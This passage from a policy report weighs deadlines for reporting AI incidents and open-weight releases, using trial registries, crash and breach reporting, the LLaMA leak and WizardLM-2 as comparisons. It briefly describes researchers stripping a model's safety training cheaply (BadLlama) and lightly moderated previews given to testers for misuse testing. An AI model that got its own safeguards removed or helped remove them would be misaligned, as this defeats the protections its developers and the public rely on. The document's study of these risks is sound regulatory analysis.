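Cruise filed its first report on time but left out the dragging. The short deadline doesn't explain the omission, because lawyers hired by Cruise later found that senior staff knew about the dragging by the morning after the crash, and the second report still didn't mention it. Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million in September 2024 and, two months later, a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report. An AI regulator that checked only whether reports arrived on time would have counted both reports as successes.

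NHTSA has also questioned late reports. In August 2025 it opened an inquiry into Tesla after the company reported crashes that had happened several months earlier. Tesla attributed the delay to a fault in its data collection and said it had fixed the fault. No one can calculate a compliance rate from NHTSA's data, because they include only the crashes that companies reported.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) relaxed the rules from 16 June 2025. Companies now have to report within five calendar days of notice, and Mayer Brown (2025) notes that the separate ten-day report is gone. FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025) reports that companies also no longer have to file at least one report a month. This change may matter more for enforcement, because a company with nothing to report previously had to confirm this, so NHTSA knew when a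 filing was missing. Now a company that files nothing may have had no crashes or may not have reported them.

### Dietary supplements

Dietary supplements are a close comparison for AI models because American companies can sell them without government approval but must notify the government about some of them. The law sets one deadline for notice before release and another after it.

A manufacturer that claims a supplement supports normal body functions (for example, "calcium builds strong bones") must notify the FDA within 30 days after first selling the product with that claim. The notice gives the wording of the claim and identifies the product, but the company keeps its scientific evidence rather than submitting it. A manufacturer using a new dietary ingredient must generally notify the FDA at least 75 days before selling the product and explain why it expects the ingredient to be safe.

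In a 2012 report, the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services examined the notices that supplement manufacturers must file for health claims. Investigators selected 127 supplements sold for weight loss or immune support and found that the FDA couldn't readily determine whether the manufacturers had filed the required notices. Seven percent of the products lacked a required disclaimer, and 20% claimed to treat or prevent disease, which these rules prohibit. The investigators didn't choose the products at random, so these percentages may not apply to the whole industry. They recommended that the FDA make its notification system more organised, complete and accurate.

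A filing deadline, whether before or after release, is of little use if officials can't match the notices to the products on sale. In 2016 the FDA estimated that more than 55,600 supplements were on the market and that companies introduced 5,560 more each year. In over two decades, it had received fewer than 1,000 of the pre-release notices required for new ingredients. Nobody knows how many notices were missing, because many new products contain only old ingredients and need no notice, and companies decide for themselves whether an ingredient is new.

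Senator Dick Durbin has proposed requiring companies to list all their supplements with the FDA. This would give officials a list of products to check the other filings against, as the trial registry does. Unregistered frontier models should be easier to find than unregistered supplements, because there are few developers and they usually announce their products. But models used only inside a company and modified open-weight models are harder to find.

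### Cyber incidents

Laws on cyber incidents set short reporting deadlines with different triggers. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation to report a personal data breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. The organisation can send information in stages but must explain a late report.

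The 72-hour deadline for reporting a data breach starts when a company becomes "aware" of the breach, and companies can dispute when that was. Booking.com, the travel website, heard on 13 January 2019 that criminals had obtained customers' data, but it didn't report the breach until 7 February. The Dutch regulator counted from 13 January, found the report 22 days late and fined the company €475,000. If the 72 hours had started only when Booking.com finished its own investigation, the company could have argued that it was on time.

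US securities law lets a company's own finding start the time limit. Under a rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023, a listed company must disclose a cyber incident within four business days of determining that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The company must make that determination "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident, but the rule doesn't set a number of days. For example, if a company discovers a breach on Monday 4 May and decides on Monday 18 May that it is material, disclosure is due by Friday 22 May.

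Evidence is mixed on whether companies delay this finding. The law firm Paul Hastings studied 75 disclosures by 48 companies in roughly the first year of the rule and found that 78% came within eight days of discovery, which suggests that most companies that disclosed did not wait long. But the study couldn't include companies that never found their incidents material.

An older study by Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne (2018) compared cyberattacks that companies had disclosed with attacks that they had withheld and outsiders later discovered. Share prices fell by about 0.7% for disclosed attacks and 3.6% for withheld ones in the month of discovery. The researchers concluded that managers tend to withhold the more serious attacks. But investors may also have been punishing the concealment, which would make the withheld attacks look worse than they were.

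Another SEC case shows how internal reviews can cause a company to miss a short deadline. Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, learned of an intrusion in April 2021. Separate rules for exchanges required immediate notice to the SEC unless the company could immediately conclude that the effect was minimal. The company took four days to reach that conclusion, and its security staff didn't tell legal and compliance officers at its subsidiaries for several days. In 2024, the company agreed to pay $10 million.

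A 2022 US law on critical infrastructure has a reporting trigger much like the one in Illinois's AI law. Operators in fields such as energy and health care would have to report a major cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it had occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. There is no compliance record yet because these duties take effect only once the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issues a final rule. The agency proposed a rule in April 2024, missed Congress's October 2025 deadline for finalizing it, and moved its target to May 2026.

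### Short deadlines and thin reports

Short deadlines can produce unnecessary or incomplete reports. In September 2018, less than four months after the GDPR took effect, a deputy commissioner at Britain's data protection regulator said its breach line was receiving about 500 calls a week. In about a third of them, the caller decided after talking to staff that the breach didn't need reporting. He also complained of incomplete reports. Paul Hastings found that fewer than 10% of the SEC disclosures it studied described the incident's material impact.

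But companies also write incomplete reports when they have more time. Redscan, a British security company, examined 182 breach reports from the year before the 72-hour rule. Businesses took 21 days on average to report a breach after discovering it, yet in 93% of the reports they didn't specify the impact or said they didn't know it. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the deadline, since the companies, breaches and forms all differed.

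### Conditions associated with compliance

The table compares the main filings. A dash means that no usable compliance measure exists.

| Filing | Trigger | Window | Measured result | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial results, US | Last measurement of the main outcome | 12 months | 40.9% of 4,209 trials on time | Daily fines possible, none by July 2026 |
| Trial results, EU | End of the trial | 12 months | 49.5% of 7,274 trials reported at all | No routine fines |
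| Device accidents, US | Any employee becomes aware | 30 days | About 70% of 4.4 million reports demonstrably on time | Civil fines only for more serious failures |
| Automated-driving crashes, US | Notice from any source | 1 day, now 5 | — | $1.5 million from Cruise |
| Supplement health claims, US | First sale with the claim | 30 days | — | FDA can act against the product |
| New supplement ingredients, US | First sale | 75 days beforehand | — | FDA can act against the product |
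| Personal data breaches, EU | Awareness | 72 hours | — | Fines of up to €10 million or 2% of turnover |
| Cyber incidents at listed companies, US | The company finds the incident material | 4 business days | — | SEC penalties |

The table can't show which deadline length works best, because the filings also differ in content, penalties and type of company. In the table, trial results miss their 12-month deadline more often than device accident reports miss their 30-day deadline, but writing up a trial is more work than reporting an accident, and the device figure leaves out accidents nobody reported.

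A clear rule makes missed deadlines easier to prove. *Compliance with results reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* (Anderson, Chiswell and colleagues, 2015) found that sponsors reported results within a year for only 13.4% of American trials that ended between 2008 and 2012. The 2017 rule used registry entries to define which trials were covered, and DeVito and colleagues found that sponsors reported 40.9% of those trials on time. The clearer law may have caused part of the increase, but the two percentages aren't exactly comparable because the earlier study included some trials that the law didn't cover.

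Automatic detection helps outsiders find missing results, but the low compliance rate for trials shows that it isn't enough. Regular fines could plausibly improve compliance, but this is largely untested for trials because the FDA has never fined a sponsor for missing results. The strongest evidence that an expected penalty changes behaviour is the journals' refusal to publish unregistered trials. There was no control group, but registrations rose so much and so close to the editors' deadline that other explanations seem unlikely.

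Sponsors with more experience and staff also tend to comply more often. European Pharmaceutical Review's *Less than half of US clinical trials comply with reporting regulations* reports that the most experienced sponsors filed 66% of their results on time, compared with 21% for the least experienced. Companies filed 50% on time, while the US government filed 31% for its own trials. In *FDA Focuses on Closing the Clinical Trial Reporting Gap for Research Integrity*, Tidmarsh, who then led the FDA's drug centre, suggested that large companies do better because they have departments for this work. The link between staff and compliance is only a correlation, and large companies have another reason to comply because they depend on the FDA to approve their products.

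Northmoor is more like an experienced drug company than a small research group, so the 41% figure may be too low for frontier developers. Hobbyists who modify open-weight models are probably more like the sponsors that filed 21% on time.

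## What changes when released copies cannot be recalled?

A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't delete weights that other people have downloaded. If officials learn of a danger a month after the weights are published, they can warn the people at risk but can't recall the model. A filing deadline after release is therefore harder to justify for open-weight models than for hosted ones, and it is better to tell officials about a powerful open-weight model before publication. Mistral, a French AI company, showed in October 2026 that this can be practical when it offered a new model as a hosted service for 23 days before publishing the weights.

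### Why downloaded weights stay in circulation

Every request to a hosted model passes through a server that the developer or a cloud company controls. If Northmoor hosts Curlew and finds that criminals are using it to break into hospital computer systems, Northmoor can close their accounts, block that kind of request for everyone or shut the model down. Each measure takes effect from the next request.

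Now suppose that Northmoor publishes Curlew's weights. People download a set of files, and the software that runs them never needs to contact Northmoor again. If Northmoor later deletes its download page, copies can survive in several ways:

- Other people upload the same files to other websites, or share them through BitTorrent, a system in which users' computers send pieces of a file to each other without a central server.
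- Companies and individuals keep private copies that nobody else knows about.
- Users compress the model by storing each of its numbers less precisely, which is called quantisation. A model with one trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter but only 0.5 terabytes at 4 bits.
- Users train the model further or merge it with another one, and publish the resulting derivative model under a new name.

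Compressed and derivative models are also harder to recognise. A hosting site can find exact copies of a withdrawn file by comparing hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. Quantising or retraining a model changes its weights, so the new file has a different hash. The site must then rely on the uploader's description or compare the weights statistically, which takes much more work.

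### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA, a language model, on 24 February 2023. It gave the weights only to researchers it approved, under a non-commercial licence. On 3 March, a BitTorrent link to the weights appeared on the message board 4chan.

Meta asked websites to take the copies down. Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, complied with requests that Meta sent on 6 March. Meta also sent a request to GitHub, a code-sharing site. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reports that Meta's request called the copy an unauthorised distribution of its property. Later that month GitHub removed a script that downloaded LLaMA from a mirror. These requests worked on the pages they named but couldn't affect the torrent or private copies. Meanwhile, the copies became easier to use when the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, free software for running LLaMA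 on ordinary computers, on 10 March.

Stanford researchers made the chatbot Alpaca by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA. According to a US Senate letter of June 2023, they took Alpaca offline shortly after release because it gave false and troubling answers. They could do this because the public used the chatbot through a website, whereas Meta had no equivalent way to withdraw LLaMA.

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta 95 days after the weights of its LLaMA model leaked. They asked whether Meta had assessed the risk that the weights would spread beyond approved researchers, and what it had done since the leak to track them. Meta's answers could help Congress write a law, but the question about risk would have been more useful in February 2023, before the leak.

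The leak also exposes a gap in California's definition of deployment. Meta told Vice that it shared LLaMA with researchers "to help us evaluate and improve those models". California's SB 53 doesn't count access as deployment if its primary purpose is developing or evaluating the model. If the law had existed in 2023 and had covered LLaMA, Meta could have argued that it hadn't deployed the model. The exclusion makes sense when testers use a hosted model, since the developer can end their access, but it makes less sense when they receive the weights, because any of them can leak the file. A rule for open-weight models should therefore apply when the weights first leave the developer's control, whatever the recipients intend to do with them.

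### Microsoft's withdrawal of WizardLM-2

On 15 April 2024, Microsoft researchers published the weights of WizardLM-2, a family of language models, and deleted them within hours. The next day, in a social media post reproduced by Android Authority, the team apologised and said it had accidentally skipped toxicity testing, which checks whether a model produces abusive or offensive text.

By the time Microsoft deleted WizardLM 2, several people had already downloaded the model and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*. OctoAI, which ran open models for paying customers, had put the largest version on its servers. OctoAI kept the model available and did its own toxicity test, according to its *Toxicity test results for WizardLM 2 8x22B*.

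OctoAI listed the model as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", after the Mistral model that Microsoft's team had modified. The company explained this openly, but an official who searched its catalogue for "WizardLM" might have found nothing.

Other people made compressed copies of WizardLM-2-8x22B. The full model has 141 billion parameters and takes up about 282 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. The version on Hugging Face's *WizardLM-2-8x22B-4bit* page is split into 15 files, most of them about 5 gigabytes, and the whole set would fit easily on a cheap external drive. A different user supplied the version on Hugging Face's *WizardLM-2-8x22B-GGUF* page.

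In July 2026, 27 months after Microsoft withdrew WizardLM 2 8x22B, anyone could still download one of the re-uploaded copies from Hugging Face, one of the best-known sites in the industry. The copy's page showed 9,808 downloads in the previous month, though the number of people who downloaded it may be lower because automated systems often download the same files repeatedly.

Microsoft had less legal power over copies of WizardLM-2 than Meta had over copies of LLaMA, because Microsoft had published its model under the Apache 2.0 licence. That licence lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the work, and the publisher can't revoke it as long as users follow its terms. Hugging Face therefore had no obvious copyright reason to remove the re-uploads.

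The missing test concerned offensive language, so the episode isn't evidence that Microsoft released a dangerous model. But it shows that a late report would have achieved little, since a 30-day deadline would have given Microsoft until 15 May to report a mistake it had already announced on 16 April. A short form due before publication, with a space for test results, would have had a fair chance of preventing the mistake, because the person filling it in would have had no results to enter.

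### Withdrawn datasets and model families

Researchers have studied the spread of withdrawn datasets in more detail than the spread of withdrawn models. DukeMTMC was a collection of videos of people on Duke University's campus, which researchers used to develop software that tracks people from one camera to another. Duke took it down in June 2019 after a public backlash. In *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan found at least 135 papers that used the data and came out after that date.

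Of those papers, 116 used datasets that other people had derived from DukeMTMC, according to *The importance of tracking dataset retractions and updates* (2020), a blog post about the research. Even if Duke had deleted every copy of the original files, the deletion might have affected only the other 19.

The full study, *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021), examined nearly 1,000 papers citing DukeMTMC and two other collections of images of people. It identified derivative datasets and models as one source of continuing ethical problems. Use in academic papers is the easiest to find because researchers normally name their data. A company that trained a surveillance product on DukeMTMC would probably not have announced it, so the figure of 135 is a minimum.

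Models now spread in a similar way on a much larger scale. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), Benjamin Laufer, Hamidah Oderinwale and Jon Kleinberg analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and reconstructed family trees linking modified models to the ones they came from. Over successive generations, licences tended to become more permissive, often in breach of the original terms, and model cards shorter. If Northmoor published a warning about Curlew in its model card, a person who downloaded a derivative of a derivative might never see it. The study could trace only publicly uploaded models, so the number of private derivatives can't be determined from it.

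### What a report after release can still do

A late report can still protect potential victims. Suppose that a month after publishing Curlew's weights, Northmoor discovers that the model can exploit a flaw in the appointment software used by 300 hospitals. If Northmoor tells an authority, officials can alert the software's maker, which can fix the flaw. A hospital that installs the update is then safe from that attack by any copy of Curlew, including compressed, modified and private copies. If Northmoor had only offered Curlew as a hosted model, it might have stopped the attack by changing the model. Because the weights are public, somebody has to fix the software instead, which can take weeks.

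If a report includes the hashes of Curlew's files and a list of known derivatives, hosting sites can remove those models, attach a warning to them or stop running them on their own servers. A determined criminal will find a torrent, but many casual users won't look beyond the main platforms. Officials can also ask the makers of popular derivatives to check whether the dangerous ability survived their changes.

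Other developers can use what is reported about a released model in their next release. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, describes small language models trained on data filtered to remove text about biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to teach them this knowledge, though they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. Developers have to filter the data before training, so a report about a released model could help improve its next version but not the copies already released.

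No report can retrieve a copy, add safeguards to it or reveal who is using it. Northmoor can publish a safer version, but people who prefer the dangerous one will keep it. Publishing the report could make matters worse by alerting them to what the old version can do. Officials should therefore usually keep the details confidential until the people at risk have had time to protect themselves.

### Notice before publishing weights

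On 6 October 2026, Mistral opened a public preview of Mistral Large 4, a one-trillion-parameter model that users could at first reach only through servers. Mistral promised to publish the weights by the end of the month, and *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave the date as 27 October. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported their release on 29 October, two days after that date but within Mistral's own deadline.

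Mistral used the gap for security testing. It gave cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and public authorities access to the same model with lighter moderation and extended cyber abilities, so that they could try to misuse it. The Tribune's *Mistral launches 1-trillion-parameter Large 4 model, plans open-weight release by month-end* described this as real-world testing, and ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* reported that Mistral would release the weights after the tests were complete. At least some officials could therefore examine the model while Mistral could still withhold the weights. But Mistral chose the testers and decided what to publish about their work. It announced the testing without naming the public authorities involved, and when it released the weights, it quoted favourable test results from Booz Allen, a consulting firm. A legal requirement to give notice would at least guarantee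 that a particular authority received the information.

The model that Mistral published was not the one it had previewed. It trained the model for three more weeks, and the scores changed.

| Measure | Preview | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test | 28% | 41% |
| CyberGym-E2E, which involves reproducing and fixing real software flaws | 82% | 79% |
| Artificial Analysis Cyber Index, which averages three security tests | 50 | 51 |
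| Harmful cyber requests refused | 95% | 97% |

The programming and refusal figures come from Mistral. The preview's two security scores come from the Tom's Hardware article *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*.

If Mistral had filed a notice on 6 October, the notice would have described a model much weaker at programming than the one it later published. A notice rule would therefore also need to require developers to repeat the main safety tests on the final version and confirm the results just before publication.

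The harder decision is whether a change to the model should restart the notice period. If changes never restarted it, a developer could give notice of a weak model and publish a much stronger one, but if every change did, a developer that keeps improving its model could never publish it. A sensible compromise would restart the period only when a dangerous ability rises substantially. Under that rule, the one-point change in Mistral's Cyber Index score wouldn't restart it.

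It isn't clear which reporting laws covered Mistral Large 4. Mistral trained it on 3,800 Nvidia chips. If each chip sustained 10^15 operations per second, the cluster would need about 305 days to reach the 10^26-operation threshold in American state laws and about 30 days to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25. By this rough estimate, the model's training probably used too little compute for the state laws to apply, but may have used enough for the EU's strictest rules.

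If it is, European rules already provide something close to advance notice. Mistral has signed the EU's Code of Practice, which requires signatories to file a Model Report when they place a systemic-risk model on the market. Offering a model through a hosted service counts as placing it on the market, so the report would have been due on 6 October, 23 days before Mistral released the weights. The report would have preceded the weights only because Mistral started with a hosted preview. If it had published the weights on the first day, it could have filed the report that same day.

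A notice period could also create a security risk if officials or outside testers received the weights. LLaMA leaked within a week after Meta sent it to approved researchers. Mistral's testers could use a hosted version, which is safer and enough for most tests. Some tests require changing the weights, for example to see how easily someone could remove the safeguards. The developer can let outside experts run these tests on its own computers.

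Some developers, such as university groups, may be able to publish a model but not to pay for servers to host a preview for thousands of people. They could still send a notice with test results and wait before uploading the files. Waiting would have no benefit for a small model that adds nothing to what people can already download, so a notice rule should cover only the most capable models.

### The dispute over open weights

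Supporters of open weights have good reasons to dislike anything that discourages publication. Outside researchers can inspect an open-weight model, test it without the developer's permission and build on it. Blumenthal and Hawley acknowledged in their letter to Meta that open models can help people find and fix vulnerabilities, and that a field controlled by a few companies could stifle innovation and competition.

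Their letter still alarmed Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. In an interview reproduced in the institute's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*, he said that open source is an easy target because officials find it hard to control and closed developers want the competition gone. He called the letter a threat and an example of the "politics of intimidation".

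Mistral makes a newer argument that defenders of computer systems need open models. Proving that a software flaw is real often means attacking it, and some closed models refuse to help. Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 0% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1% on CyberGym-E2E. Both models declined some tasks. Mistral adds that a security team could lose access to a hosted model in the middle of an attack. Mistral uses this argument to sell its models, but the US government's nineteen-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models showed that the risk of losing access is real.

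Other supporters argue that open weights add little risk. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed judging a model by its marginal risk, meaning how much more harm people could do with it than with existing tools such as search engines. For most kinds of misuse they examined, they found too little research to determine the marginal risk. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on communications policy, concluded that the evidence didn't justify restricting open weights. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act.

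OpenAI measured marginal risk before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Eric Wallace and colleagues reported that this model was still weaker than OpenAI's best closed model at the time, and that it added little, if anything, to the biological abilities of existing open models. Mistral could make a similar case for Mistral Large 4, because another open-weight model, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, had already scored 56 on the Cyber Index, five points more than Mistral's published version.

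A model's marginal risk is measured against what is already available, and each release raises that baseline. If ten developers in turn each published a model 5% more dangerous than the last, each could truthfully call its own contribution small, but the tenth model would be about 63% more dangerous than the model that preceded the first (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63).

The 2026 scores also suggest that open models can be strong enough to matter. MiMo scored 56 on the Cyber Index, the same as Grok 4.7, a leading closed model. GPT-6 Astra scored only 33, mainly because it declined tasks in one of the three tests. On another, DeepsecBench, Astra scored 37% and MiMo 26%. So the best open models still trail the best closed ones on some difficult work, but come close on other work that could help an attacker.

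A developer also cannot rely on a published model's refusals. Mistral's 97% refusal rate applies only to the unmodified model. In *BadLlama* (2023), Pranav Gade and colleagues removed most of the safety training from a version of Llama 2, Meta's successor to LLaMA, for less than $200, without damaging its general abilities. A trillion-parameter model would cost more to retrain than that older, much smaller one, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot stop anyone from trying.

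In July 2025, OpenAI postponed the release of gpt-oss to run more safety tests. Sam Altman explained that the company couldn't pull the weights back once they were out.

Officials can require notice without settling the whole dispute. Researchers, small companies and security teams would still get the same files, only later. The delay would hurt some of them, especially defenders who need the model during an attack, but giving vetted defenders early access, as Mistral did, can reduce that harm. Thierer's concern about intimidation is harder to answer, because an official who receives advance notice may pressure the developer even without legal power to block the release. A legislature could reduce this risk by automatically allowing publication when the notice period ends, unless a court orders otherwise. With that protection, advance notice seems justified for the most capable open-weight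 models.

### Who should report on copies and modified models?

If someone modifies Curlew and the modified version causes an accident, Northmoor may learn of it only after others do. New York's RAISE Act makes some allowance for the limited knowledge a developer may have of third parties' modifications. This is fair, because Northmoor can't describe changes it has never seen, but it should still have to act on what it does know. If a hospital sends Northmoor convincing evidence that a modified Curlew has injured a patient, the company may have the "reasonable belief" that starts New York's 72-hour reporting period.

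The person who modified the model usually knows more, but often has no duty to report. Someone who uses little computing power to fine-tune a frontier model may not count as a frontier developer under California's law, and New York's law is similar.

The EU uses a different compute test. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If Curlew took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, the cut-off would be about 6.7 × 10^25. Even Northmoor's 20,000 chips would need 39 days to reach it. A modifier that exceeded the cut-off would have to notify the Commission and assess the model's risks, like any other provider of a systemic-risk model.

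This test identifies companies that have changed a model enough to make it, in effect, a new one, but it doesn't identify dangerous modifications. Someone who strips out Curlew's safeguards for a few hundred or a few thousand dollars falls far below the cut-off, while a company that spends a month training it on Finnish history might exceed it. A better reporting rule would add a second test based on purpose, covering anyone who deliberately removes a frontier model's safeguards against catastrophic misuse and publishes the result. The form could be very short, with the name of the original model, the change and a contact address. Some people would ignore the rule or publish anonymously, but legitimate researchers who study safeguards would have an easy way to comply.

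Article 53 of the EU AI Act also exempts developers of some open-weight models from preparing technical documentation for the AI Office and for companies that build on the model. To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence. LLaMA's original licence, which banned commercial use, would not qualify. Exempt developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training material. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. This is the right limit, because examining published weights doesn't reveal which safety tests the developer ran or what it found.

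Hosting sites are in the best position to trace copies. The Hugging Face page for the re-uploaded WizardLM-2 lists its base model and download count, though sites depend on uploaders to name the base model honestly. A law could require large sites to keep this information and to respond quickly when an authority warns them about a model. Requiring them to investigate every upload would be unreasonable, since Hugging Face alone hosts millions of models.

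A company that runs an open-weight model for customers, as OctoAI did, has more control than a site that only stores the files. Like the developer of a hosted model, it can see suspicious use and close accounts, so it should have a similar duty to report incidents.

| Who | What they know | A reasonable duty |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Tests, training and known weaknesses | Notice before publication, and reports of serious problems it learns about |
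| Modifier | What changed and why | A short filing for major changes or for removing important safeguards |
| Site that stores the files | Uploads, downloads and declared base models | Keep records and respond to official warnings |
| Company that runs the model for others | Customers' use and misuse | Incident reports |
| Business using its own copy | Accidents in its own operations | Incident reports to the authority, and to the developer if possible |
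| Private individual | Personal use | A voluntary reporting channel |

With so many possible reporters, an authority may receive several reports of the same accident. That is much better than receiving none because each company assumed another had reported it. To match the reports, officials need an identifier for the original model that derivatives also carry, such as a registration number in the model card. The number would help only if people kept it in the card, and the evidence that model cards get shorter suggests that many would not.

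### What could an order to recall open weights achieve?

As a last resort, the European Commission can order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model that poses a serious risk. The AI Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems rather than for models. Withdrawal means trying to stop a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall means trying to get a system back from the organisations using it, disable it or take it out of service. Both definitions cover measures "aiming" at these results, so a provider could arguably comply without fully achieving them.

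If Northmoor hosted Curlew, it could obey a recall order within hours by cutting off European customers. If it had published the weights, it could delete its download page, send other sites hashes of the files and ask them to remove their copies, and contact every business it knew to be using the model. Banks, hospitals and cloud companies in Europe would probably stop using Curlew to avoid legal trouble. But even if owners deleted 95% of 10,000 copies, anyone with one of the remaining 500 could start a new torrent. The Commission could fairly fine Northmoor for failing to contact hosting sites, but not for copies it couldn't find.

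The order could do more to limit the use of very large models, because few people own the hardware to run them. The compressed version of Mistral Large 4 runs on four Nvidia B200 or B300 chips, which cost far more than a home computer. Many users would have to rent chips from cloud companies, which could refuse to run the model if they recognised it. This obstacle will shrink as hardware improves and developers fit the same abilities into smaller models. It also wouldn't stop a foreign government or a well-funded criminal group.

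A recall could harm the people it is meant to protect, because law-abiding users, including security teams, would give up the model first while criminals kept their copies. If Curlew's main danger was its ability to find flaws in hospital software, an immediate recall would take it away from security teams before they had finished finding and fixing those flaws. The Commission could let approved security teams keep using it for a while.

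The timing of a withdrawal order would matter most. If the Commission had found a serious danger in Mistral Large 4 and ordered its withdrawal on 20 October 2026, Mistral could have closed the preview and cancelled the upload. Once the model became available for download on 29 October, carrying out the same order would also have required the cooperation of everyone who had downloaded it.

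## How long should a deadline be?

The deadline should depend on how much harm each day of delay causes and how much the developer still has to find out. If an accident is still hurting people, the developer should send a brief notice within about a day, but can take weeks to explain the causes. Before a release that can't be undone, the developer should give notice and then wait, but the wait is justified only if somebody examines the model in the meantime.

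### Acting sooner or knowing more

Suppose an invented company, Northmoor, discovers that its model Curlew has been giving customers' passwords to strangers. If Northmoor reports this the same day, officials can warn the customers, but the report may name the wrong cause or the wrong customers. If it waits a week, it will make fewer mistakes, but the strangers will have had another week to use the passwords.

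A simple formula can illustrate this trade-off. Let H be the harm from each day of silence, E the cost of the errors in a report filed at once, and T the number of days of inquiry it takes to cut the remaining error cost to about 37% of what it was. If Northmoor reports after t days, the total cost is:

Ht + E exp(−t/T)

The first part grows by the same amount every day. The second falls quickly at first and then more slowly, because engineers usually find the easy facts first. The total is lowest when another day of silence costs exactly as much as another day of inquiry saves, which happens at:

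t = T ln(E/(HT))

If HT is at least as large as E, even the first day of inquiry does more harm than good, so Northmoor should report immediately.

With invented values of T = 5 days and E = 100, the best time to report is after about 11.5 days if each day of silence causes a loss of 2, and after about 1.4 days if it causes a loss of 15. If the daily loss is 20 or more, it is best to report immediately.

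| Report filed after | Total cost if silence costs 2 a day | Total cost if silence costs 15 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 100 | 100 |
| 1.4 days | 78 | 97 |
| 3 days | 61 | 100 |
| 11.5 days | 33 | 183 |
| 15 days | 35 | 230 |
| 30 days | 60 | 450 |

When harm happens quickly, reporting too late is worse than reporting too early. An immediate report adds only 3 to the lowest possible cost, while a 15-day wait more than doubles the cost. When harm happens slowly, an immediate report costs three times as much as one on day 11 or 12, so the shortest deadline isn't always the safest choice.

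Legislators don't need a precise estimate of the harm to use this formula, because with T = 5, doubling the daily harm shortens the best deadline by about three and a half days. The formula assumes that harm accumulates steadily, but a real incident may end by itself or get much worse once criminals share a method.

If the law let Northmoor choose when to report, it would often choose the wrong date. If it bears only 2 of the 15 units of loss caused by each day without a report, it will prefer to wait 11.5 days, even though everyone together would be better off if it reported after 1.4 days.

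*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Hao, 2008) found a similar gap. In its model, a public body decides how long to keep a software flaw secret while the software's maker writes a patch to fix it. The maker typically releases the patch later than would be best for society, so the public body shortens the period. A longer period doesn't always produce a better patch, which is a reason to doubt a developer's claim that more time would mean a better report. The public body can shorten the period further if some users can protect themselves without a patch. Similarly, a hospital may be able to disconnect Curlew before Northmoor knows why it failed.

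### A short notice and a full report

A developer can avoid much of the conflict between speed and accuracy by filing twice. Suppose the harm is 15 units a day without a report, and Northmoor sends a short notice after one day. Officials warn the customers, which cuts the harm to 2 units a day, but mistakes in the notice cause 10 units of harm. Northmoor then files its full report on day 11.5. The total harm is 56 units: 15 for the first day, 10 for mistakes in the notice, 21 for the remaining 10.5 days and 10 for errors still in the full report. With the best single report, the total is 97. But if officials ignore the notice, the harm continues at 15 units a day and the notice only adds to it.

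*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a first notice within 24 hours that briefly describes the events, their effects and the developer's response so far. It also proposes 24-hour telephone lines staffed by officials, like those for American nuclear operators. American laboratories already must tell the National Institutes of Health within 24 hours if an organism escapes containment.

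Under the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive, organisations that provide essential or important services must send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and, generally, a final report within a month, according to *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026).

The form can also make early reports less misleading. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends that reporters mark each answer as known, estimated or unknown. The authority would give the first report a number that later reports repeat, and the system would record the time of every submission. If OpenAI had marked in its first notice of the Medicare breach that it was unknown whether credentials had been stolen, officials might have changed their passwords sooner.

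Developers will be reluctant to send rough notices if officials can punish them for every mistake. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. A statute could go further and rule out penalties for an honest error that the company corrects promptly. That protection should not cover leaving out facts the company already knows, as Cruise did when it omitted the dragging from its crash reports.

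### Waiting before an irreversible release

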